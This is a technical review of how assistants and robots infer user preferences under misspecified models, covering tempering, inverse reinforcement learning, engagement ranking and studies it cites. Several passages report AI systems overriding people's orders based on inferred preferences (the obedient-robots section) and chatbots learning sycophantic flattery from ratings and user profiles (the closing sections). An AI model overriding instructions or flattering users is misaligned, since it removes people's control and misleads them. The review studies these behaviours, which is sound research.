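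Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, tried a method that takes less computation than SafeBayes. SafeBayes was impractical for their model of how word meanings change, because fitting the model once could take hours. They simulated new data from each tempered posterior, checked whether the real data looked typical, and chose the lowest power that passed the check at the 10% level. This improved predictions in every example they studied, but they called the work exploratory and said they could easily construct cases where it fails.

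Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that the check can't use the data to choose the power η in linear regression with bell-curve noise and an uninformative prior. If the noise variance is known and the prior is flat, the check gives the same result at every power. If the variance is unknown and the prior is the standard uninformative one, the result varies with η but doesn't depend on the data, so the chosen power is fixed before any data are collected. It is usually the lowest candidate. In Le's simulations, choosing the power this way produced 90% prediction intervals that contained 97% to 99% of outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from held-out selection. The proof doesn't apply to informative priors, and a population prior for users would normally be informative. But Le warns that with an informative prior, the check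 may be detecting a conflict between the prior and the data rather than a bad likelihood.

### When the power hardly matters

With enough data, the choice of power may make little difference to a model's predictions. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that tempering has almost no effect on them in moderate to large samples. In one of their simulations, predictions were about equally good over a wide range of powers between 0.01 and 100. At any fixed power above zero, the posterior eventually gathers around the same closest fit, so the predictions become those of that fit, as in the shared-error example.

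This result is consistent with the success of SafeBayes because the proof assumes that the posterior gathers around the closest fit, and in the regression the ordinary Bayesian posterior didn't do so until the sample was very large. The result also covers powers that shrink as data accumulate, provided that the total weight of the data keeps growing, but not Miller and Dunson's cap, which stops that growth.

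The power can matter a lot in small samples. McLatchie and colleagues found that it still affected some predictions after 100 yes-or-no observations. Lee and colleagues respond that the large-sample case isn't very relevant when a model has many parameters relative to the data. This is often true of user models, because each user may supply only a few conversations, as in Chen and colleagues' data. That is too little data to choose a power for each user separately, which is another reason to choose it using data from many users at once.

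### What tempering cannot repair

Tempering weakens the evidence but doesn't reverse its direction. If the model's predictions tend to have the wrong sign (a negative calibration slope), the best power is therefore zero, which gives the generic default.

A single power also can't correct a model whose errors are larger for some signals than for others. In the brief-or-detailed example, one short message should multiply the odds that a user wants brevity by 1.29, but the user model multiplies them by 4.5, which a power of 0.17 would correct. A long message should divide the odds by 3, but the user model divides them by 8, which requires a power of 0.53. With only one message, any power below 0.27 stops the assistant from switching to brief answers and restores the default's payoff of 0.60, but with many messages a fixed power only delays the mistake.

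Here too, capping the total weight of a user's messages does better. Suppose the cap is 0.6 of one message. After a very long history, the assistant's probability that the user wants brevity is 46% for a user who wants detail and 57% for one who wants brevity, so it gives both the right kind of answer. But this works only because the prior favours detail and offsets the misread messages. If 60% of users wanted brevity, the prior and the misread messages would both favour brief answers, and no power would get detailed answers to the users who want them.

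A tempered model relies more on the population prior, so a poor prior does more harm. Suppose the assistant in the single-signal example also believes that the average user's ideal is 1.5 standard deviations longer than it is. The loss is then 1.41 without tempering and 1.67 at η = 0.125, the power that was best when the prior was right. The best power is now about 0.4, with a loss of 1.24. The prior can also give too little probability to some users' preferences. Grünwald and van Ommen note in the *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”* that tempering doesn't help with that fault.

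The same supplement considers models that aim at the wrong target. A bell-curve model finds the mean of what a person chooses. If a user usually wants two sentences but occasionally wants ten pages, the mean is a length that the user never wants, and tempering will not move the model to the median. Grünwald and van Ommen suggest replacing the likelihood with the loss that matters for the decision:

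$$q_\eta(\theta \mid x) \propto e^{-\eta \sum_i \ell(\theta, x_i)}\, p(\theta)$$

With absolute error as the loss ℓ, the posterior concentrates around the median. Choosing ℓ to target a quantity in this way works for one decision, or for several that need the same quantity. The method leaves open what to do when decisions need different quantities, as they may when a single profile influences everything a chatbot writes. It also needs data that measure the right loss. If the assistant records only which tracks a user plays, no choice of ℓ will show that fast music is bad for falling asleep.

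Grünwald and van Ommen suggest also treating a power well below 1 as a sign that the model can't be right as it stands and that the designer may need to change it.

### Tempering only the suspect data

Giving all of the user's data less weight wastes the data that the assistant interprets correctly. Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, reduce the weight of only the part of a model that they distrust. Suppose trustworthy data Z depend on a quantity φ, and suspect data Y depend on both φ and a second unknown, θ. For an assistant, φ could be the user's preferred response length, Z their explicit requests, Y the lengths of their messages, and θ their typing habits. The method first learns φ from Z at full weight and from Y at reduced weight, by raising the likelihood of Y to a power η between 0 and 1. It then learns θ from Y at full weight, given what it has learned about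 φ.

At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes. At η = 0 the suspect data have no influence on φ, and statisticians call this a *cut model*. Carmona and Nicholls choose η by estimating how well each version would predict new data, and they expect a value near 1 when nothing is misspecified.

We can see the advantage by adding an explicit request to the single-signal example. Suppose the request equals the user's ideal length plus noise with a variance of 1, and the assistant knows this. It still underestimates the noise in the message-length signal as before. There is no further unknown here, so only the first step matters:

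| Treatment of the data | Real expected loss |
|---|---|
| Both signals at full weight | 0.94 |
| Both signals at the best common power, 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Request at full weight, message length ignored | 0.50 |
| Request at full weight, message length at a power of 0.125 | 0.40 |

Even the best single power applied to both the request and message length does worse than ignoring message length completely, because it also gives the request less weight. If the request keeps its full weight, giving message length a little weight helps.

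A chatbot that uses some memories and ignores others does something roughly similar, with a power of 1 or 0 for each memory. A designer could try for values in between by labeling each profile entry as the user's request or the assistant's inference. But a language model may not discount the inferred entries by the right amount, so the designer would have to measure how much the labels change its answers.

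## Which wrong assumptions about how people choose do the most harm?

The most harmful wrong assumptions are those that change which preference a choice seems to support. An assistant that misjudges how carelessly people choose can often still learn what they like. But if it is wrong about which options a user had, or doesn't know about something the user cares about, it can conclude the opposite of the truth, and giving the data less weight won't reverse that conclusion.

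Most research on this question comes from robotics, in work on *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores outcomes, and learns how to act, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. The result is a user model whose likelihood is an assumption about how people choose.

### The noisy-choice model

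The usual assumption is that people choose better options exponentially more often. If option a is worth r(a, θ) to a user with preferences θ, the probability that the user picks it from a set of options C is

$$q(a \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\,r(a,\theta)/\tau}}{\sum_{a' \in C} e^{\,r(a',\theta)/\tau}}$$

Here τ is the noise level. When it is close to zero, the user almost always picks the best option, and when it is very large, the user picks at random. With two options and τ = 1, this is the logistic formula that Fradkin and colleagues fitted to the Arena votes. If one answer is worth 1 more than the other, the user picks it 73% of the time at τ = 1, 88% at τ = 0.5, and 62% at τ = 2.

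An assistant can be wrong about the noise level, about the features that make an option valuable, or about the options in C. The whole formula can also be wrong, for example if people choose in order to teach the assistant something. (It also takes for granted that people mostly choose what is good for them, which is a separate problem.)

### Obeying orders or acting on inferred preferences

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive orders from a person. One always obeys. The other treats each order as evidence about the person's preferences and takes the action it estimates the person would most prefer, even if the person ordered something else.

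The default in this comparison is the user's own instruction, not the answer that suits the average user. An instruction is often harder to improve on because it already contains information about what this user wants now. A chatbot faces the same choice when its profile of a user includes "prefers concise answers" but the user asks for a full explanation.

In the simulations, the person and the robot face ten actions in each round. Each action has ten features with random values, and its worth to the person is a weighted sum of those features. The weights are the person's preferences, which stay the same from round to round. The person chooses orders by the noisy-choice formula with τ = 2 and orders the best action only about half the time, so a robot could improve on the orders.

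Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model, acting on the average of its posterior, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. This holds for the same reason as Good's theorem, because the robot can always choose to obey. As orders accumulate, the robot comes to follow an order only when it is the best available action. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, but it learns their preferences more slowly because their orders are weaker evidence.

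### Missing and superfluous features

A robot that infers a person's preferences can do worse than an obedient robot if its list of features leaves out some that the person cares about. Milli and colleagues show this with a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the preferences that make the person's past orders most probable, with no prior. If the list instead includes irrelevant features, the robot still does better than an obedient one and eventually gains as much as a robot with the right list, because it learns that those features don't matter.

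This happens because an order reflects everything the person cares about, including features missing from the robot's model. The robot treats the influence of those features as random error, so it ignores the part of the current order that would help it most.

With unlimited data, a robot that knows k of the ten features earns about √(k/10) of the best possible reward in these simulations. Obeying the person's orders earns roughly two-thirds of it, so we estimate that the robot needs to know about half of the features before it does better than obeying.

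A robot whose model is missing features also disobeys more than it should, while one with superfluous features disobeys less. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. For an assistant, that supports adding a feature for the occasion, such as exercise or sleep when choosing music. But extra features need more data, and most users supply little. Extra features can also do harm if the noise model is wrong, as in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, where ordinary Bayesian inference used too many variables.

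### A test with ten orders

A robot can detect some missing features by checking whether any preference on its list could explain an order it receives. Suppose an assistant assumes that users want answers either as long as possible or as short as possible. If a user can choose among short, medium and long answers and asks for the medium one, neither preference makes that the best choice.

Milli and colleagues turn this idea into a test. They prove that a maximum-likelihood robot that has seen only one order will follow it whenever some set of preferences would make it the best action (as long as the robot's estimate can be large enough). If the robot often disagrees with single orders, its list of features is probably incomplete. The test works as follows:

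1. Obey the first ten orders.
2. For each one, estimate the person's preferences from that order alone, and check whether the estimate leads to the same action.
3. If the two agree almost every time, start acting on inferred preferences. Otherwise, keep obeying.

In simulations, a robot that used this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and eventually did as well when no features were missing. The test can fail to detect a missing feature if the robot has enough other features to explain almost any order. That may not matter much in this setting, because a robot that knows most of the features still does better than it would by obeying.

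The test depends on the robot using maximum likelihood. A robot with a prior may disagree with a person's first order even when its list of features is complete, so disagreement is weaker evidence that the list is incomplete.

### The wrong noise level

A robot that estimates reward weights by maximum likelihood takes the same actions whatever noise level it assumes. The noisy-choice formula depends only on the reward divided by the noise level τ, so doubling τ doubles the estimated weights and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same argument for rewards learned in one environment and applied in another.

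The Bayes-optimal robot doesn't have this protection, because it combines the orders with a prior, and the noise level determines how much the orders count, much as the assumed noise variance did in the single-signal example. Milli and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood is harder to justify for user models because it also discards the population prior, which is valuable when a user has supplied only a few conversations.

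The scale of the estimate also matters when an assistant weighs a preference against a fixed drawback, such as a longer wait. Suppose a user compares finished answers and picks the longer one 73% of the time. An assistant that assumes τ = 1 infers that the longer answer is worth 1 more to this user. If τ is really 0.5, it is worth only 0.5 more. If waiting for the longer answer makes the user worse off by 0.7, the assistant will write it when it shouldn't.

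A more serious error is to assume one noise level when some differences are harder to notice than others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses how people compare answers with limited attention. If attention is equally limited for everything, the inferred reward is only rescaled, but if it is uneven, the choices may not fit any single reward function. People can then split almost evenly between two answers that differ greatly in value.

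For example, suppose accuracy is worth 2 to a user and extra length is worth 1. The user always notices length, so they pick the longer of two otherwise identical answers 73% of the time. They notice a difference in accuracy only 30% of the time and guess when they don't, so they pick the more accurate of two otherwise identical answers 61% of the time. An assistant that assumes τ = 1 throughout infers that length is worth 1 and accuracy about 0.47. It will then choose a long, inaccurate answer over a short, accurate one, even though the short one is worth more to the user.

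*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying the assumed noise level from one comparison to another. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers.) In the example, assuming a noise level of about 4.3 for comparisons of accuracy would recover the correct value of 2. But the designer would have to know which differences users tend to miss, and can't learn this from the users' choices alone.

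### Is the user teaching the assistant?

People who know that a machine is learning from them may choose differently. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed, and both routes are equally good. If the grass is allowed, a *literal* person, who is just trying to get there, picks either route at random, while a *pedagogic* person, who is trying to teach the robot, always takes the grass.

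Suppose the person takes the pavement. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes a literal person puts the chance that grass is allowed at one-third, while a robot that assumes a pedagogic person puts it at zero. If the person is actually literal and grass is allowed, they will still take the pavement half the time, and the second robot will then be certain that grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking a literal person for a pedagogic one is never better than the reverse mistake. Let U be the payoff that the person and the robot share, with the person's type written first:

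$$U(\text{ped}, \text{ped}) \ge U(\text{ped}, \text{lit}) \ge U(\text{lit}, \text{lit}) \ge U(\text{lit}, \text{ped})$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal person does. The proof works for any task in which the person and the robot want the same outcome, but it does not establish how large the differences are.

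They then used data from an experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid towards a goal. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that another person would learn from their route and that this learner's points would increase their bonus. The robot had to guess the rules from the route.

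As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that not everyone taught in the way the pedagogic model assumed, and the literal model described 30% of the would-be teachers better. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal robot, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

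Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's routes better didn't help. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring preferences. The example can be restated using message length. Of three users who want brief answers, two write short messages and one writes medium ones. Of six users who want detail, two write medium messages and four write long ones. Model A has these frequencies right. Model B wrongly assumes that two-thirds of the users who want detail write medium messages, rather than one-third. Both models start from even odds between brevity and detail. For a user who writes medium messages, model A gives a 50% chance of wanting detail and model B gives 67%. Model B is correct, because two of the three users who write medium messages want detail.

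Model B does better because its error makes up for a bad prior. Braghieri showed that this can happen. With the right prior of two-thirds, model A would also give 67%. A designer who improves only the likelihood can therefore make the inferences worse.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes a more recent case for the pedagogic assumption. It describes a situation in which a robot that reads actions literally can only become so confident about a person's goal, while a robot that expects the person to consider what it will learn from their actions can identify the goal from a single action. But the proof covers people who come arbitrarily close to choosing perfectly, and the participants in the grid experiment didn't follow even the noisy version of the teaching model.

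Language models may also read too much into what people say. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested models on ambiguous instructions from two speakers, one who left things for the listener to infer and one who meant only what she literally said. With the literal speaker, feedback sometimes indicated that inferring more than she said was probably a mistake. Claude still inferred more in 92.4% of those cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%. Some human participants also kept inferring more, but became less confident.

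### Which options did the user have?

A choice is evidence of a person's preferences only relative to the options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger packet in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

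This error can reverse the conclusion completely. Suppose an app offers a user a one-line answer or a summary. The user wants long answers, so they pick the summary. The assistant wrongly thinks the options were a summary, a page and a full report, so it concludes that the user wanted the shortest. To put numbers on this, suppose that each step up in length is worth either +1 or −1 to a user, with even odds and a noise level of 1:

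| Options the assistant assumes | Inferred chance that the user wants long answers |
|---|---|
| One line, summary (correct) | 73% |
| Summary, page, report | 12% |
| One line, summary, page, report | 27% |

More choices of the same kind would make the assistant more certain of the wrong answer.

Freedman and colleagues measured how much reward a robot loses when it is wrong about which routes a person considered. In simulated grids where the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, they compared it with a robot given the correct set of routes. The median loss was zero for every kind of error they tested, because the robot often ended up with the same plan anyway.

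The mean cost varied much more. It was 0.23 when the robot's assumed set contained all of the person's routes plus a better one. It was 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7, when the best route in the robot's set wasn't available to the person and the person also had routes outside that set. Under these conditions, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set, as the summary was in the example.

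Some errors about which options a person had were harmless on average. If the person would make the same choice from the real set of options and the assumed one, swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain, so the gains and losses cancel across randomly chosen pairs of sets.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options. In the app example, this raises the inferred chance from 12% to 27%, which is better, though it still favours the wrong conclusion. But the peanut example is a case of assuming too many options, and so is another of their simulations. In that simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot inferred that the person had rejected the best route, which led to a loss of 0.67.

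It is safer to record what the user saw. This is easy when a user votes between two answers on a screen, though they may not have read both carefully. It is much harder when a user types a request, because the assistant doesn't know which other requests they considered. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) reviews ways to find out. One is to survey people, but they may just list the options they like. Another is to treat the set of options they considered as unknown and allow for every possibility, but ten options have 1,024 possible subsets. The paper proposes using the options people have chosen in the past as the set. An assistant that did this could learn how a user ranks the kinds of answers they have chosen before, but not whether they would like a kind they had never chosen.

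### Do small errors stay small?

No model of how people choose will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only slightly wrong inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred preferences, but that under certain assumptions the resulting error is also small.

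Hong and colleagues' bad case applies when options vary continuously, as answer length does. For any assumed model and any set of observed choices, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose preferences it gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person has an inflated liking for exactly the options that appear in the data, but only within ranges so narrow that the overall probabilities barely change. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

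Their good case is a bound on the average squared error of the estimate:

$$E\big[\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E\big[D(P \,\|\, q_{\theta^*})\big]$$

θ* is what the user really wants and θ̂ is the estimate. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the user's real choice probabilities and the ones the model predicts for someone with those preferences. If the divergence halves, so does the bound.

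The bound requires a single set of preferences that fits the data best. It also requires *strong log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of each choice's probability, plotted against the preference, curves downwards everywhere by at least c. Roughly, once a stronger preference has made an option less attractive, an even stronger one can't make it attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because they come to like chocolate more. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition. In their task, going up is the best move when the goal is worth less than 4 or more than 6, but not in between.

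The bound also depends on the size of c. In a choice between two options whose values differ by θ, with a noise level of 1, the curvature c is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the first option. The bound is 8 times the divergence at p = 0.5 and about 200 times at p = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weak if a user would behave almost the same way across a range of preferences, as may be true of hints like message length.

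Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They ask which errors leave the conclusions exactly right when data are unlimited. If the inferred reward only has to identify the best course of action, the noisy-choice model tolerates any user who picks the best option more often than the others. If the reward has to rank every course of action correctly, the model tolerates only a wrong noise level. A model that assumes people always choose the best option tolerates no error, even by the easier standard. So a user model can be accurate enough for a single decision but too inaccurate to use for many.

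In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a nearly correct model of how people choose is not guaranteed to give nearly correct rankings, contrary to what they expected in their earlier paper. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means the functions rank all courses of action identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means the rankings are practically unrelated. If the model is even slightly wrong about how much people discount future rewards, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can be 0.5 or more.

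For example, suppose a task has two steps, and the user values the second step's reward at 95% of its face value because it comes later. If we add 95 to the first reward and subtract 100 from the second, the total value to the user is unchanged. The user behaves the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from that behaviour which rewards are the real ones. But for someone who values later rewards at 90%, the same change adds 5 to the total, which could easily alter the best choice. However close the two rates are, a large enough change to the rewards makes the difference between them matter.

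An error about what people expect their actions to do has the same effect. Suppose two users think that "explain more" is equally likely to produce a worked example, a longer list or a formal proof. The first values each of these at 1, while the second values the example at −1 and the others at 2. Both expect an average value of 1, so they make the request equally often. An assistant that assumes users always expect an example will infer that both users like examples.

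Hong and colleagues also analyse a wrong discount rate. Their bound on the divergence is proportional to the error in the rate, but it can be too loose to be useful. One of their test grids has five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount rate of 0.98. If the model assumes 0.97 instead, the bound on the divergence is 500. The unknown preference in that test can only be between 1 and 4, so the squared error in estimating it can't exceed 9 even without the bound.

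Their experiments are more reassuring than the bound. They simulated people who were short-sighted, who underestimated the randomness in their surroundings, or who were still learning a task. They also collected data from ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In every case, the estimate improved as the model of the person improved, and they saw no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the estimate. But each test had only one unknown number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so there was no way to raise one reward and lower another while keeping the behaviour the same.

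The two sides therefore disagree mainly because they make different assumptions and judge models differently. Hong and colleagues assume a unique best fit and well-behaved choices, average over the data, and measure the distance between preference parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be small even when two reward functions rank everything in opposite orders. They assume neither a unique fit nor well-behaved choices, and they count a model as unreliable if it fails for any possible reward function, however strange.

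A user model that estimates only preferred length is closer to the experiments than a free-text profile or a large reward model, which both allow more of the bad cases. A good population prior would help, because few users love the first half of a task and hate the second half by almost exactly the amount needed to cancel out. Skalse and Abate note that their analysis can also cover a restricted set of likely reward functions, and that some of their negative results might then disappear.

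*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more hopeful result for people who are slightly mistaken about their own goals. With enough data, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the person's own mistaken objective would, so the method doesn't make the mistake worse. However, the proof assumes that the person behaves exactly as the noisy-choice model predicts for some preferences close to their true ones, so it doesn't cover someone who overlooked half of the options.

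According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that designers can't, in general, avoid these assumptions by using the same data to learn both what people prefer and how they choose. Someone who keeps picking short answers may like them, or may like long ones and choose badly, and their choices alone don't show which. The 2025 paper instead trains a system to predict rewards directly from imperfect behaviour, without specifying in advance how people make mistakes. For an assistant, the stated preferences of a sample of users could be the training data.

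The link between behaviour and preferences may also change as people get used to the assistant. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even methods that account for people's mistakes usually assume that the way people choose stays fixed. A new user who accepts short answers because they don't know they can ask for more may behave quite differently a month later, even though their preferences haven't changed.

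## What if the model predicts choices well but the choices do not help the user?

An assistant that predicts people's choices more accurately can serve them worse if those choices are a poor guide to what helps them. The errors in the last section led an assistant to misread the preference behind a choice. Here the assistant identifies the preference correctly, but satisfying it does the user little good.

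### Better predictions, worse answers

Let c be the answer length a user would pick after seeing several versions, and d the length that would help them most. Suppose c and d have the same mean and standard deviation across users, and measure both in standard deviations from that mean. Let ρ be their correlation. If ρ is 0.3, users who pick answers one standard deviation shorter than average are helped most, on average, by answers only 0.3 standard deviations shorter.

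The assistant predicts c as well as its data allow and answers at the predicted length. Suppose it predicts a share R² of the variation in choices, and its data contain no information about d beyond what they reveal about c. Its expected loss is then

$$1 + (1 - 2\rho)\,R^2$$

| Share of the variation in choices that the model predicts | Loss if ρ = 0.3 | Loss if ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the default) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
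| 25% | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 1.40 | 0.60 |

When ρ is below one half, every improvement in predicting choices makes the answers worse. This is the same slope test as before. The user model's calibration slope is 1 for choices, so it looks perfect in any test on choices, but its slope is only 0.3 for what helps the user.

With perfect predictions of c, moving 30% of the way from the default to the prediction would cut the loss to 0.91. But finding that weight requires data on what helped users, not just on what they chose.

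### Choosing between plans

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer 300 maths and trivia questions with the help of step-by-step plans written by language models. Before each question, a user saw two plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately or quickly, or called it a tie. The experimenters then randomly assigned the user one of the two plans to follow, regardless of which they had picked. Users had a calculator for the maths, a search tool for the trivia, and three minutes per question.

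Balepur and colleagues measured success by whether users answered correctly on the first attempt and how quickly they did so. Because a skilled user can make a bad plan look good, they combined the two measures using item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a question's difficulty from the ability of the person answering it. They judged a plan more helpful if it made the question easier.

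The plan most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where chance would give 50%. Six reward models did about as badly, at 51% to 60%. Users also did about as well with the plans they had personally rejected as with the ones they had picked, so their picks did not show which plans suited them individually. A user model that predicted every pick perfectly would therefore have gained them almost nothing.

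Users preferred shorter plans and, on trivia questions, plans that repeated words from the question. Shorter plans helped somewhat on trivia but not on maths. In one maths question about a basketball player, most users preferred a plan that added up the points from all 15 games before dividing, perhaps because the method was familiar. Only 30% of the people who followed that plan got the answer right on the first attempt, compared with 100% of those who followed the other plan.

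Some users may have picked carelessly, since their choice didn't affect which plan they got. Users also had to judge the plans before trying them, which is harder than judging an answer after using it. And the tasks had right answers, whereas for something like tone, we may be able to learn almost everything about what is good for a user from what they pick.

### Acting on impulse

People can also choose badly because they don't stop to think. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to the host of a party who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl somewhere else. A host who considers only the guest's behaviour will refill the bowl in both cases.

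In their model, a user views items one at a time. Each item is worth v to the user's reflective side, until that side has had enough. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. Viewing an item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. But the user has an impulsive side too, and with probability p an item has enough pull that the user goes on to the next one without thinking. The expected number of items viewed is

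$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the expected benefit to the user is

$$\frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term comes from the items the user wanted and the second from those they viewed after they had had enough. If the benefit would be negative, the reflective side keeps the user away from the platform altogether. For example, with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5:

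| Pull of the content (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that sees only how long people stay will raise p to 0.8 and think it has tripled the benefit to users, when it has removed all of it. The platform in this model wants only to make users better off, but it makes this mistake because it measures their benefit by time spent. Long sessions can also be good for users. If the platform had instead raised q to 5/6 with no impulsive pull, users would also have viewed six items, and they would have gained 12.

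Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the gap can also arise when content holds people's interest for longer but is worth less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. An assistant whose designers reward long conversations could fail in the same way. Engagement is a fair guide when no content has much pull and all of it is about equally valuable. A platform can check whether these conditions hold by surveying people after they leave and seeing whether satisfaction falls as sessions get longer.

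### Engagement ranking against a chronological feed

Twitter's two feeds allow a comparison between a user model and a default. The main feed ranked tweets by how likely the user was to reply, retweet or linger. The alternative feed showed the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. It made no predictions, but it wasn't fully generic because users chose whom to follow.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected the first ten tweets from each feed for 806 users in February 2023. They showed each user the tweets in random order and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one. (This Milli is also the first author of the study of obedient robots.)

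Milli and colleagues found that users rated tweets from the engagement feed 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those from the chronological feed, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets in the engagement feed also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement feed kept people on the site for longer. An evaluation that averaged users' ratings over all topics would have shown the user model doing slightly better than the default and missed that it did worse on politics.

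These ratings measure what people say they want to see, not their well-being. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment in which they paid 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and had no significant effect on well-being. The extra engagement apparently did them little good and no obvious harm. The switch also led them to follow a larger number of conservative activists, whom they tended to keep following after the algorithm was turned off. A chronological feed therefore partly reflects what an algorithm showed its user earlier.

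### Profiles and flattery

Users can prefer a chatbot that doesn't help them when it is *sycophantic*, meaning that it agrees with them or flatters them when they need correction. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or didn't. Those with the endorsing chatbot were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologize or make amends, by about half a point. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were more inclined to use it again, so a user model trained on their ratings would learn to flatter them.

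The harm is uncertain for two reasons. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not what they did. They also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, investigated where sycophancy comes from. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification, since agreeing with a correct claim is helpful. They first examined three large datasets of human votes between pairs of answers and found that voters had only a weak preference for agreement. In the dataset with the largest effect, voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the dataset with the smallest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest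 where agreement was appropriate. However, when Arena users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points.

Automated grading can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to reward agreement, such as supportiveness or social harmony. They then trained a small model on grades from another language model, using rubrics that emphasized these values. Models trained this way agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics that played down the same values.

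User profiles had a larger effect. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt an assistant into agreeing with a particular fictional person, and sent them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile:

| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of the person sending the message | +7.0 percentage points |
| The same profile, followed by a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
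| Profile of a different person | Little change |
| Long technical conversation only | −1.5 |

The matched profile, which was accurate, increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). The wrong profile was almost harmless. If the problem were a misspecified user model, we would expect the wrong profile to do more harm than the accurate one. A designer who responded to these errors by making profiles more accurate could make the problem worse.

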